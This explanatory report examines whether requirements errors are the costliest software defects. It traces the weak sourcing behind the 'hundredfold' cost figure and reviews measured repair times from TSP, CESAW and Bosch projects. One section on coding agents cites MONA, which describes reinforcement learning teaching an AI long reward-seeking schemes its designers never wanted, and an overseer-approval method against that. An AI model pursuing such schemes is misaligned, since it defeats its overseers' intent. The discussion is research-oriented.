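# Requirements errors as the costliest defects in software engineering, and whether AI coding agents inherit them

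## What is a requirements error?

A requirements error is a mistake in what someone asks a piece of software to do. If the request was right and the programmer got the code wrong, the mistake is a coding error. Since the 1970s, software engineers have taught that requirements errors are the most expensive kind, often adding that a late repair costs 100 times as much as an early one. People now give a good deal of programming to AI systems, which also work from written instructions. Whether requirements errors are the most expensive mistakes for these systems is a separate question from whether they are for human teams, and it needs separate evidence. Both questions require clearer definitions than the usual claim provides.

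### Requirements and specifications

IEEE's *Software Engineering Terminology* (1990), a glossary from the professional body for electrical and computer engineers, defines "requirement" in three ways. It can be a condition or capability that a user needs to solve a problem or reach an objective, or a condition that a system must meet to satisfy a contract, standard or other formal document. It can also be the written record of either. Newer standards have replaced the glossary, but version 4.0 of the *SWEBOK Guide*, a handbook of accepted practice in software engineering, uses the same definition.

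Requirements errors arise when the written requirements don't match what is needed. For counting these errors, a requirement is a statement of what software must do or a condition it must meet, and a specification is the set of requirements the builders work from. A requirements error is a requirement that is wrong, missing, ambiguous, contradictory or too narrow. A coding error is a fault a programmer introduces while implementing a correct requirement.

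A two-line message to a programmer, human or AI, counts as a specification if the programmer works from it. Practitioners still disagree about whether to write requirements down at all. According to the *SWEBOK Guide*, the answer depends on factors such as staff turnover and the risk of getting the requirements wrong.

Some researchers also distinguish the human mistake from the flaw it leaves in the requirements document. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, a study of an automotive project at Bosch, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski call the mistake an "error" and the flaw a "defect". They tried to classify the mistakes too, but gave up because the results depended on the analyst. Most of the evidence on cost concerns the flaws, so this report can use "requirements error" for both.

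### Five ways to get a refund rule wrong

Suppose the owner of an online shop needs customers to get back everything they paid if an order is cancelled before the parcel leaves the warehouse, no matter who cancels it. The refund must arrive within 14 calendar days of the cancellation. The person who writes the specification can miss that need in at least five ways.

| Kind of error | Text of the specification | Result |
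|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Refund within 40 days of the cancellation | Some customers wait nearly six weeks |
| Missing | No deadline anywhere | The programmer picks a deadline, or none |
| Ambiguous | Refund within 14 days | The programmer counts working days |
| Contradictory | Refund within 14 calendar days; on another page, send all refunds on the first of the month | An order cancelled on the 3rd cannot satisfy both |
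| Too narrow | Refund when the customer presses "Cancel" on the website | A customer who cancels by telephone gets nothing |

The *SWEBOK Guide* names two of these, incompleteness and ambiguity, as the main problems on real projects. In the guide, a requirement is ambiguous if it has several possible readings and only one is correct. Even ordinary words can cause this. One requirement in the Bosch project used the word "average" without specifying which samples to include, and different readings give results that do not look wrong at first sight.

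The error in the last row of the table has no class of its own in the scheme that Langenfeld and colleagues took from an older IEEE standard. That scheme has classes for incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous and inconsistent requirements, and four more for faults such as poor traceability. The closest match in the *SWEBOK Guide* is a warning about statements that describe a solution instead of the problem. Its remedy is to keep asking why the requirement exists until the answer is that the stakeholder's problem would stay unsolved without it, which usually takes two or three rounds. For the refund requirement, the first answer is that customers cancel by pressing the button. The second is that the shop should not keep money for goods it never sent, which also applies when customers cancel by telephone.

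A rule that is too narrow could also be described as a rule with something missing, so the line between the two errors is not sharp. Even with written definitions for their eight classes, Langenfeld and colleagues got only 75% agreement when they re-checked a sample of 16 reports. An experienced programmer may notice a missing deadline and ask about it, but the button rule seems complete, so nothing prompts a question.

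The five kinds of error differ in how much a reader must know to find them. A careful reader who knows nothing about the shop can spot the contradiction and probably the ambiguity, because both are visible on the page. The 40 days and the button are clear, consistent and easy to build, so only someone who knows what the owner needs or knows the law on refunds has a reason to object.

### Where an error starts and where it surfaces

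Suppose an analyst types "40" instead of "14" in a specification in March. A programmer builds the rule in May, a tester passes it in June, and the first customer complains in September. This is a requirements error that surfaced in operation. If the specification had been right and the programmer had typed "40" in May, it would have been a coding error. If the tester had then caught it in June, it would have survived one stage, whereas the analyst's error survived three.

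Comparing the costs of errors requires a record of both the phase where each error entered and the phase where it was found. The Bosch reports give both phases, along with the hours spent on repair, for errors that got past the requirements reviews. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) similarly measures delay as the gap between the phase that introduced an issue and the phase that resolved it. A log that records only where errors were found is of little use for this comparison, because it groups day-old errors found in testing with year-old ones.

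A requirements error can also go undetected for longer than a coding error, because it can exist before any code is written. It can surface at any stage, from the first requirements review to years after release. Any cost that grows with an error's age will therefore fall most heavily on requirements errors. Teams that write requirements just in time, for one small piece of software after another, shorten the time a requirements error can go undetected but do not eliminate it.

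### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the code meets the specification, while validation checks whether the specification, and the software built from it, meet the need. The usage of "validation" has shifted. IEEE's 1990 glossary defines it as a check against "specified requirements", and a shop that pays refunds after 39 days passes both checks by that definition. The *SWEBOK Guide* describes requirements validation as gaining confidence that the requirements represent the stakeholders' true needs. This sense is more useful because it gives a name to the check that the shop would fail.

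Most software tests are verification, which compares the code with the specification. The tester reads "40 days" in the specification and writes a test that cancels an order, moves the clock forward 40 days and looks for the refund. Software that pays on day 39 passes, and the test is working correctly because the code matches the specification. The problem is worse with the rule about the button. Every test presses the button, because the specification mentions no other way to cancel. The tests may run every line of the shop's code and still never try a telephone cancellation, because no code exists for it.

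It helps if the client takes part in writing the tests. An acceptance test checks that the finished software does what the client asked for, and in one common practice engineers and business experts agree on a set of these tests before any design or construction begins. The *SWEBOK Guide* points out that a test of the form "given this input, we expect that output" becomes a requirement when "we expect" is replaced with "the software shall produce". Such tests deal with ambiguity quite well. For example, a test case with a cancellation on 1 June and a refund by 15 June makes it clear that the deadline is counted in calendar days, not working days. The tests do not by themselves deal with incompleteness, since nobody writes a test for a telephone call that nobody thought of. The *Guide* recommends adding systematic techniques, such as tests at boundary values, to make gaps less likely. Boundary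 tests would check days 14 and 15, but they would not reveal that the telephone call had been left out.

Catching an error of that sort requires knowledge from outside the document. A clerk who answers the shop's telephones could spot it when reviewing the rule, or the owner could try a prototype and ask where the telephone orders go. Reviews and prototypes are both standard validation methods, and both depend on involving someone who has that knowledge.

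### Three claims about cost

Menzies and colleagues asked working programmers about a well-known "law" from the software writer Robert Glass, which says that requirements errors are the most expensive to fix when found in production and the cheapest to fix when found early. The law compares late discovery with early discovery, and requirements errors with every other kind of error. People who repeat it often also mean that most of the money lost to defects can be traced to bad requirements. These three claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

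Cost of delay is how much more an error costs to repair when it is discovered late than the same kind of error costs when it is discovered early. The hundredfold figure is a claim about this difference. Measuring it requires repair times for errors that entered at the same stage but were discovered at different ones. Nobody can discover the same error twice, so the comparison has to use different errors, and those that survive several rounds of checking may have been more difficult all along. In that case, a long repair late in the project reflects the difficulty as much as the delay.

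Cost by origin is how much longer a requirements error takes to fix than a coding error found at the same stage. Measuring it requires hours for both kinds of error, so a record of requirements errors alone, like the one from Bosch, is not enough.

To calculate what share of all defect cost begins in requirements, one needs a record of every error from every stage, including the trivial ones that a reviewer fixed in minutes. The record must give the origin and cost of each error.

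How long an error takes to fix can depend on when it is found or on what type of error it is, as two hypothetical firms show. At the first, any error takes 2 hours to fix in testing and 20 hours after release, because every release involves the same paperwork and redeployment. Late discovery makes the fix take ten times as long, whether the error is in the requirements or the code. At the second firm, a requirements error takes 10 hours to fix and a coding error takes 2, regardless of when they are found. But if the second firm makes 10 requirements errors and 200 coding errors in a year, it spends 100 hours fixing the requirements errors and 400 hours fixing the coding errors. It would save more time by halving its coding errors than by eliminating its requirements errors.

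The first two claims can also be hard to tell apart in real data. If the cost of a repair rises with the number of stages an error has survived, a requirements error will cost more to fix than a coding error found in the same test simply because it was made earlier. This effect of delay will look like a special property of requirements errors.

"Cost" here usually means effort, measured in hours of work. Langenfeld and colleagues count all the work involved in the repair, from changing the document to writing new code and tests. Hours don't measure the harm the error did before anyone caught it, such as losing the customers who waited six weeks for their money.

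### Coding agents and subgoals

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a task. Its specification is mostly whatever the user typed. The instruction "Add refunds for cancelled orders" is underspecified, meaning it lacks information the agent needs to choose the intended result. The agent can guess or ask the user for clarification. The other kinds of requirements error also carry over, since a user can mistype "14" as "40" just as an analyst can.

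In larger jobs, a planner divides the work into subgoals, each a bounded task handed to a worker as part of a larger aim. Engineers have a similar concept called a "derived requirement", an old aerospace term for a requirement that comes from inside the development team rather than from an outside stakeholder. The *SWEBOK Guide* gives the example of an architect who decides to build a system as a chain of filters, each of which passes its output to the next. This is a design decision from the client's point of view, but the team building one of the filters takes it as a given requirement.

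A planner's mistake reaches the worker as an instruction. If the owner wants fewer complaints about refunds, and the planner asks a worker for "the function that runs when a customer presses Cancel", the worker can write that function flawlessly and telephone customers will still complain. The worker could notice the mistake only if the planner had also passed on the owner's aim. Researchers who study this with agents mostly record whether the agent completed its task, whereas those who study human projects record hours of repair. A fall in an agent's success rate therefore cannot confirm or refute a cost ratio like the hundredfold figure.

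The split between human planner and AI worker also matters for AI safety, because some proposals for keeping AI under control have AI systems do short tasks while people do the long-range planning. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that a firm run wholly by AI would probably have no great advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, since the world is too chaotic for extra intelligence to add much to long-term strategy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a related idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, gives an AI credit for early actions that lead to reward many steps later, so it can learn long schemes that score well but that its designers would never have wanted. MONA gives the AI credit only for the current step, and an overseer provides the foresight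 by rating how useful that step looks for the future, without waiting for the outcome. The overseer approves steps but does not write subgoals, so the match with planner and worker is loose. The AI will not learn good strategies that the overseer cannot follow, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems. An overseer with a mistaken idea of the goal would presumably reward mistaken steps. In a toy grid world, the method tolerated noisy ratings fairly well if the AI could plan somewhat further ahead for itself, but random noise is less harmful than a consistent error such as 40 days in place of 14. If only people do the planning, errors in their subgoals limit what the AI workers can achieve, unless the workers can notice those errors and raise them.

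## Where does the hundredfold cost figure come from?

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American aerospace firm TRW, published the first version of the cost curve in 1976. Most people copy the version in his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. Menzies and colleagues traced the citations in papers, books and blog posts, and nearly all led to the textbook or to Boehm's related articles. Four popular works that make the claim have more than 14,500 citations between them, and the evidence in all four goes back to the textbook.

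### Boehm's curve

Boehm's chart has the phases of a project along the bottom and the relative cost of fixing an error up the side. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) describes a rising diagonal line in the 1976 version and a second exponential line, with a smaller slope, in later ones. An exponential rise looks straight only on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. If the phases are requirements, design, coding, testing and operation, a cost that climbs from 1 to 100 grows by a factor of about 3.2 at each of the four steps, and one that climbs from 1 to 5 grows by a factor of about 1.5. On the chart, the first line ends about three times as high as the second, although the final cost is 20 times as large.

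The steep line comes from large systems at IBM, TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs, and the flatter line from small projects. Menzies and colleagues could not tell from the GTE source, or from Boehm's own 1976 paper on TRW, whether "cost" meant hours of work or money spent, which would include things like materials and travel. None of the four sources published its data points, so nobody can redraw the line, see how widely the projects scattered around it, or check whether the errors found late were harder to fix to begin with.

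Even the size of the cost increase depends on which chart people copy. In one chart adapted from the 1981 book, the cost of fixing a requirements error rises 40-fold by acceptance testing. In another, the line for large projects reaches 100 before delivery.

All of this concerns the first of the three claims, the cost of delay. Boehm's chart cannot be used to test the other two because it has no matching line for coding errors and does not show how many errors there were.

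Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering – As It Is*, argued that settling every requirement with the client at the start and then freezing the list generally fails because requirements change too much. He cited an IBM software group in which the average project saw a 25% change in its requirements during development, even though IBM set those requirements itself. Some of these changes presumably reflected things nobody could have known at the start. Such late changes are expensive, but they should not count towards the cost of delay because there was no cheap early repair to compare them with.

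### How "100 times" became "often 100 times"

Boehm included the claim in a 1987 list of ten findings about software. Boehm and Basili (2001) revised that list in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*. They kept the claim in first place but added the word "often", writing that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times more expensive than doing so during requirements and design.

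They gave two reasons for the change. The ratio is more like 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and good architecture can reduce it considerably even for large critical ones, because most repairs then stay inside one small module. Their example was CCPDS-R, a million-line system described in a book by the software manager Walker Royce. Menzies and colleagues also cite Royce's account of a million-line missile defence system, where design changes took about twice the effort of changes to code and tests, and the cost of a fix rose only slowly through the later phases.

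Even with the qualification, Boehm and Basili's 2001 wording refers to "a software problem" and is not limited to requirements errors. Problems found during requirements and design must have started there, since no code exists yet, but those found after delivery also include coding errors. Unless the underlying studies separated the two kinds, part of the difference in cost could come from the kinds of errors being compared rather than from when they were found.

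The same list also touches on the third claim, about the share of all defect cost. Boehm and Basili estimated that projects spend 40 to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, meaning repairs that could have been made earlier for less money or prevented altogether. The two major sources they named were hastily specified requirements and designs that cover only the normal case, so that unusual cases force large changes later. They did not estimate how much rework came from each, so the list does not support the popular belief that bad requirements account for most defect cost.

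Robert Glass cited this article for his "law" about late requirements errors, but his version omits the article's "often" and its exception for small systems. Menzies and colleagues surveyed programmers about the law, recruiting them through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and screening them with a test of basic knowledge. Sixteen programmers rated the law. Their median agreement was 5 out of 5, and it was the most accepted of the 11 laws in the survey. Thirty researchers from the committees of two leading software engineering conferences gave a median of 4 both to the law and to a broader statement that errors of any kind cost more to fix the longer they stay in the system.

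Sixteen people is a very small sample, so the survey is better evidence that the belief is common than of how common it is. The researchers who disagreed with the law mostly wrote that changing requirements can be expensive, but that this depends on the development process and on how adaptable the architecture is. Boehm and Basili had made a similar point.

### The IBM course notes

A more precise set of numbers comes from Roger Pressman's *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, a textbook that has sold more than three million copies. According to Pressman, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and between 60 and 100 after release. He wrote that the ratios were based on actual cost data from large projects, and cited 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute".

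Laurent Bossavit investigated this institute in a research note titled *Rubric*. He found that Claude Burrill, who seems to have worked there, had described it as an educational unit of IBM that ran advanced courses for managers and computer professionals. It was based in Los Angeles, was operating as early as 1967, and had a new name by 1982. Bossavit concluded that the institute trained people and did not do research, so it is wrong to call the ratios "an IBM study". An instructor may well have taken them from real projects, but nobody has identified which ones. Any such data would date from 1981 at the latest and could be as old as 1967.

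People who cited the ratios gradually lost sight of where they came from. Bossavit's second note follows the changes:

- In 2003, an article by Geer and colleagues called the course notes a "monograph" and did not mention Pressman.
- In 2006, Mukesh Soni wrote on a website about quality management that the institute "has reported" the figures. He also garbled them. In his version, an error found after release costs up to 100 times more than one found in the maintenance phase, although maintenance takes place after release.
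- When Bossavit searched for part of Soni's sentence, he found about 130 matches on the web and nine in scholarly articles.

Companies that sell testing tools also repeat the attribution. For example, Synopsys' *Cost to Fix Bugs During Each SDLC Phase* says the institute "reported" a sixfold increase.

Hillel Wayne (2021) went further than Bossavit, writing in his newsletter *Computer Things* that the IBM study "doesn't exist" and that, as far as anyone knows, the chart is made up. Bossavit's evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody has found a study behind the numbers. The institute existed, and Pressman probably saw the numbers in a course.

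Even if the data were found, the ratios would measure only how much more it costs to fix an error later. They start from errors found during design, so they leave out the most important saving for a requirements error, which comes from catching it before design begins. They also don't distinguish requirements errors from design errors.

People cite a real IBM paper from this period for similar figures, but it provides little evidence for them. The paper is Michael Fagan's 1976 study of inspections, in which colleagues read through designs and code to look for errors. It was the first reference Graham Lee checked behind a cost table by the software writer Steve McConnell. In *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development*, Lee reported that Fagan mentioned a factor of 10 to 100 only as an anecdote about projects without inspections. The study itself measured how much time inspections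 saved.

### Grady's chart

Robert Grady's 1999 conference talk, *An Economic Release Decision Model*, is also often cited. IfSQ's *Catching defects during testing is 10 times more expensive* lists it, along with Fagan's paper, as support for the claim that construction errors cost 10 times more to fix in system testing and 10 to 25 times more after release. Other authors cite Grady beneath a bar chart showing the cost of correcting a requirements error rising from the requirements phase to operation.

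The bars in Grady's own chart stand for the activity in which people created the defect: specification, design, coding or testing. The length of each bar is the cost of fixing that defect after release, relative to the cost of fixing it shortly after someone made it. The bar for specification defects is the longest. In the chart that other authors substituted, the origin of the error stays the same and the time of discovery varies.

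Grady's chart shows, for each origin, how many times more a defect costs to fix after release than at once. Because each bar is relative to its own starting point, the chart doesn't quite show how costs compare between origins. Suppose a specification defect takes 1 hour to fix at once and 20 hours after release, while a coding defect takes 4 hours at once and 40 hours after release. The specification bar would be twice as long, at 20 against 10, yet the coding defect would take twice as many hours to fix after release. Grady's chart also leaves out the phases between those two points, which make up the whole content of the chart that replaced it.

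Grady wrote in a 1989 *Hewlett-Packard Journal* article that his study had not accurately recorded the time engineers spent on fixes, so he used average times from several other studies. The 1999 talk, which he gave after retiring, probably summarised the same work. If so, people who cite Grady as independent confirmation are partly citing the older studies again.

Readers of the usual charts would be unlikely to notice a substitution like this. *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, a paper about errors in computer chips, traces some of the same references and notes that nearly all such charts omit how their makers defined cost and the phase in which the defects were introduced.

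### NASA's table of earlier studies

*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) gives some of the highest figures. It sets the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1 unit. The cost then rises to between 3 and 8 units in design, 7 to 16 during the build, 21 to 78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation.

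These ranges came from three methods. One added up individual costs, another broke down a total cost, and the third used a hypothetical project. The results apply to systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. Fixing an error in such a system may mean rebuilding or retesting equipment, which isn't part of fixing an online shop's software. The top of the last range is also more than 50 times the bottom, and the range includes both 30 and 100.

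The report also contains a table of nine earlier results, presented as studies of how error costs grow. Menzies and colleagues checked the evidence behind each one and found that only Boehm's 1981 book used data from real projects.

| What the figures rest on | Requirements | Design | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects (Boehm's 1981 book) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Unknown, no entry in the bibliography | 1 | 3 | 5 | 37 |
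| Extrapolation from defect counts in one project | 1 | 3 | 7 | 51 |
| Fictitious example | – | 5 | 33 | 75 |
| Fictitious example, second case | – | – | 10 | 40 |
| Fictitious example, third case | – | – | 10 | 40 |
| Fictitious example from another work | 1 | 20 | 45 | 250 |
| No source given | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pen-and-paper exercise | – | 5 | – | 50 |

Seven of the nine figures for testing lie between 37 and 75, but this isn't good agreement between independent studies, because four of the seven come from invented examples or an exercise. Their writers may have picked numbers that resembled the ones they already knew. The extrapolation in the third row started from a real project, but from its defect counts, which don't measure what the defects cost to fix.

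The table's weakness does not affect the NASA team's own estimates. Menzies and colleagues counted those separately, as evidence from five NASA projects, and noted that the resulting curve fits Boehm's precisely. Both the table and the estimates concern requirements errors found at different stages, so they are evidence about the cost of delay but not about the other two claims.

### Evidence from outside the citation chain

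The hundredfold figure could still be right even though people cited the wrong source for it. Some reports of very large ratios don't depend on the IBM course notes or on Grady. In 2002 Forrest Shull and colleagues described a series of online workshops with industry experts. According to Menzies and colleagues, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects a defect cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as early in the project. These reports are the closest thing to direct support for the hundredfold figure, but the participants supplied no raw data, so readers can't check what they counted or whether they were comparing similar defects.

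Shull's report also included figures from NASA's Johnson Space Center that show a much smaller increase. For certain classes of noncritical defect, a fix took 1.2 hours on average early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Shull and Menzies later coauthored the 2016 paper, which found no consistent rise in repair time across 171 projects.

The rest of the older evidence is similarly mixed. A 1995 report from the telecommunications firm Nortel described an exponential increase in the cost of patching software in the field compared with fixing it in system test. A 2007 report on 19 organisations also reported an exponential rise, but apparently from a survey rather than logged repairs. At Hughes Aircraft, Willis and colleagues (1998) tabulated the effort to fix more than 66,000 defects by the phases in which each was introduced and removed. Records in this form can separate the cost of delay from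 the cost by origin. Part of the published tables is obscured, but Menzies and colleagues read them as evidence that costs need not rise exponentially, or even rise at every step. The data points are missing here too, which weakens the evidence for and against the claim equally.

Wayne tentatively sided with the claim, for a less direct reason. He looked for evidence that some bugs are much more expensive than others, then asked where the expensive ones come from. In one analysis by the software researcher Dewayne Perry, the bugs that took six days or more to fix included features that interfered with each other and unacceptable performance across the whole system. Wayne thinks people can catch such problems more easily while working on requirements and models than while writing code. He called his argument "handwavey" and had not checked the other papers he used for major mistakes. He also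 acknowledged having an interest in the answer because he teaches formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking designs before anyone builds them.

Wayne's argument better fits the claim that the cost of fixing a defect depends on where it originated than the claim that the cost rises with delay. If problems with the overall design take six days to fix, they may take several days whenever someone finds them. His evidence is a reason to look hard for design problems, but it doesn't show how much the cost grows with each month of waiting.

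Peter Ladkin, who works on the safety of computer systems, made a more practical defence in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (2018), whose title refers to Bossavit's book about software folklore, *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. He agreed with Bossavit that nobody has proven the claim. But people who bid for software projects have to guess at costs anyway, and he thought a roughly indicative number was better than none. He credited Boehm with a multiplier of 4.6 per phase, which reaches about 97 after three phases, and noted that others use 10. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* takes a similar middle position. It dismisses the outsized ratios as folklore but reports a general upward trend in repair times.

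The exact ratio matters because plausible values often lead to different decisions. Suppose a team is considering a 20-hour review of its requirements and expects to find four errors that take 1 hour each to fix now. If each error would take 5 hours to fix after release, the review saves 16 hours of repair work, which is less time than the review takes. If each would take 100 hours, it saves 396. Boehm and Basili drew much the same distinction in 2001, when they recommended a less formal process of continuous prototyping for small systems with a ratio near 5 to 1. A team that applies the hundredfold figure to such a system will spend too much time on its requirements document.

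## What do measured repair times show?

Two studies of human teams improve on the older curves because they used repair times that engineers had logged. Menzies and colleagues studied 171 software projects and found that older errors did not consistently take longer to fix. Langenfeld and colleagues studied one long project at Bosch and found that errors discovered late took several times as many hours to fix as those discovered early. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what each group counted as an error and as a repair.

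### How the 171 projects kept time

All 171 projects used the Team Software Process (TSP), a method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University for planning and tracking work. TSP developers time their work with a stopwatch tool and subtract interruptions. For each defect, they log the phases in which it was introduced and removed, and a coach checks the records before sending them to the institute. By November 2014, the institute had 47,376 defect logs from 212 projects. Menzies and colleagues left out 41 projects with fewer than 30 defects each. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute, which promotes TSP, and they disclosed this in the paper.

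Most of the projects were small. The median team had 6 people, and the median project lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code. Banking systems, consumer applications, engineering design tools and aviation software were among the most common products.

In TSP, a defect is any change needed to make a finished piece of work correct. A spelling mistake counts as a defect if a developer finds it in a review, but not if the developer corrects it while still typing. About a quarter of the logged fixes were simple changes to documentation.

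Menzies and colleagues calculated the time per defect by dividing all the working time on a task, such as a review or a test session, by the number of defects logged against that task. If three people each spend 30 minutes reviewing a design and find six defects, each defect counts as 15 minutes. Developers also estimated how long each fix took, but Menzies and colleagues did not use these estimates because they leave out time spent on shared work, such as meetings and running the tests.

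Under this method, the time recorded for each defect includes a share of the search as well as the repair. If a slow test suite finds only two defects, both get long times, so the method tends to overstate how much time late-found defects take. That makes the absence of a steep rise more convincing. But the method hides differences between defects found together. Suppose a three-hour test session finds a misspelt message, which takes five minutes to deal with, and a misunderstood requirement, which takes the rest. The method records 90 minutes for each.

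### Requirements errors found early and late

Menzies and colleagues looked for what they called the delayed issue effect, in which errors become "very much more" difficult to fix the longer they stay in a project. They counted the cost in a phase as very much more if it exceeded the sum of the costs in all earlier phases. The figures of 1, 5, 10 and 50 from Boehm's textbook meet this definition, since 50 is more than 16, the sum of the first three. The definition is demanding. A cost that rose by half at every phase would be 17 times as high by the eighth phase, but it would fail the definition from the third phase onwards. A cost that rises at a constant rate must at least double at each step to pass in every phase.

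The definition did not decide the result, though, because the statistical test asked a milder question: did repair times differ by more than a small amount between phases? For each phase of origin, Menzies and colleagues grouped the errors by the phase that removed them and reported the groups with at least 30 errors. A procedure called Scott-Knott then looked for the split that put the groups' typical repair times furthest apart. It kept the split only if the difference passed two checks:

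- A bootstrap test, which redraws samples from the data many times to see whether chance could explain the difference, had to reach 99% confidence.
- A repair picked at random from the slower side had to take longer than one from the faster side at least 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Groups that the procedure could not split received the same rank. All eight groups of requirements errors did.

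| Where the team removed the requirements error | Median repair (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements inspection | 12 | 40 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

In TSP, a review is a check of one's own work and an inspection is a check by colleagues. A unit test covers one piece of the software, an integration test several pieces combined, and a system test the whole. The 90th percentile is the time that one repair in ten exceeded.

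Repair times change little until integration test, when the median rises to 2.5 times its starting value. In system test, the median is 1.8 times its starting value and the 90th percentile is three times its starting value. The statistical test found no significant difference between these figures and the earlier ones, but this is weak evidence that they are the same. The middle half of the repair times in system test covered a range of 108 minutes, compared with 20 minutes in requirements review, and the group may contain as few as 30 errors. A test on data like that could miss a real doubling or tripling, but it could not miss a 40-fold rise like the one in the chart adapted from Boehm's book.

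The only difference that passed the test was for errors made in planning, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in requirements review and 24 in unit test. One passage in the paper gives the largest rise for requirements errors as between 2.16 and 4.37 times, which doesn't match the tables, but even the higher figure is far below the traditional ones. Menzies and colleagues also split the projects into subsets, in case a steep rise in some projects was being offset by others. They found no such rise, but the largest subset had only 17 projects, and they concluded that they could not test for the effect at that level.

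Greg Wilson, who had taught the rising cost curve for more than twenty years, wrote in a 2021 review of Menzies and colleagues' paper that costs don't rise that way. His conclusion goes further than the paper, which claims only that nobody can assume the effect always holds.

### Requirements errors compared with coding errors

Menzies and colleagues did not test whether requirements errors take longer to fix than coding errors found at the same stage. The rough comparison below is simple arithmetic on figures from their tables, with no significance test. Each cell gives the median repair time in minutes, with the 90th percentile in brackets.

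| Removed in | Requirements errors | Design errors | Coding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | 13 (45) | 9 (33) | 10 (32) |
| Unit test | 10 (40) | 11 (41) | 12 (45) |
| Integration test | 33 (95) | 17 (75) | 14 (58) |
| System test | 24 (126) | 13 (40) | 13 (47) |

In unit test, requirements errors were slightly quicker to fix than coding errors. In system test, they took nearly twice as long to fix as coding errors at the median and 2.7 times as long at the 90th percentile, though this difference may not be real.

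Delay could also explain the difference, since the requirements errors are older, but the design errors make this less likely. They are older than the coding errors, yet both had a median repair time of 13 minutes in system test. The oldest errors in the logs date from before development began, when the team checks that management has set clear goals for cost, schedule and scope. Their median in system test was 11 minutes.

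The errors logged as coming from before development are also a problem for the idea that requirements errors take unusually long to fix. Of the 148 projects whose starting phase appears in the paper, 81 started with design, so they presumably received their requirements from someone else. Those teams may have logged mistakes in the requirements as errors from before development. If so, some requirements errors are in a group that took no longer to fix than coding errors. The figures are compatible with requirements errors taking about twice as long to fix in late tests, and also with no difference.

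The published tables give repair times by origin but not the number of errors, so they aren't enough to test the third claim, about the share of all defect cost. An anonymised version of the logs is public, so someone could work out the missing counts from it.

### A larger project from the same institute

Boehm's steep line came from large systems, so a sample of mostly small projects may not be a fair test of it. The institute has also released detailed logs of 35,367 fixes, including some from a large safety-critical project. This dataset, known as CESAW, comes from *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows* (Nichols, McHale and colleagues, 2018).

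Derek Jones, who collects and reanalyses data on software engineering, used the CESAW dataset to test whether mistakes found in a later phase take longer to fix (*Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase*, Shape of Code, 2020). He chose the project with the most fixes, in which 38 people working on avionics software logged 7,503. According to *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021), this project ran from end to end and so included a lot of requirements work, whereas most teams in the collection receive their requirements and mainly write code.

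Jones fitted a curve in which repair time rises with the number of phases between the mistake and the fix, but the number of phases accounted for just 6% of the variation in repair times. Adding who made each fix to the model raised this to 14%, and the slowest people took about twice as long as the fastest. Practice made almost no difference. Jones concluded that later fixes take slightly longer, but differences between people matter more.

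Delay could still raise the average repair time substantially despite the 6% figure. A factor can double the average and explain little of the variation if individual repairs range from one minute to several hours, and a manager setting a budget needs the average. Jones fitted the data again in 2021, in the post that ACCU also carried, this time treating each review as part of its parent phase. He used a square-root curve. In its simplest form, this means that a mistake that crosses four phases takes twice as long to fix as a mistake that crosses one, which is far less than a hundredfold increase.

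Jones also found that 72% of the fixes in the log took less than ten minutes. He attributed this to the work being safety-critical, which meant the team recorded every mistake it detected. Teams on other projects would probably have fixed many of these mistakes without recording them.

CESAW does not independently confirm the 171-project result, because both sets of logs come from the same institute's database, Nichols worked on both, and some projects may be in both. Jones's curves combine errors of every origin, so they concern the cost of delay and can't show whether requirements errors are more expensive than coding errors.

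### Hours of repair at Bosch

The Bosch project developed a voltage converter for a mild hybrid car. A team of about 50 people worked on it for around five years and produced six hardware samples and 25 software versions. Langenfeld and colleagues examined 588 errors in the system requirements. Reviewers caught 509 of them in requirements reviews, and the other 79 turned up later.

Only the reports on the 79 later errors include hours of work. Langenfeld and colleagues could not determine in which phase three of these errors were discovered, so the averages by phase cover the other 76. The counts in this table are calculated from their published percentages.

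| Where the requirements error turned up | Errors | Average repair (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the requirements after the review | 14 | 3.4 |
| Design review | 15 | 5.4 |
| Module test | 2 | 16.5 |
| System test | 23 | 19.9 |
| Vehicle test | 18 | 22.7 |
| Other | 4 | 6.2 |

An error found in vehicle test took nearly seven times as long to fix as one found soon after the requirements review. But with so few errors, a single one can shift an average considerably. One contradiction involved 16 requirements, spread across several documents, that set interacting conditions on error signals. Nobody noticed it until system test, and it took 86 hours to fix. Without it, the system-test average would be about 17 hours. The three errors missing from the table took 18, 32 and 33 hours, so including them could also have changed an average noticeably.

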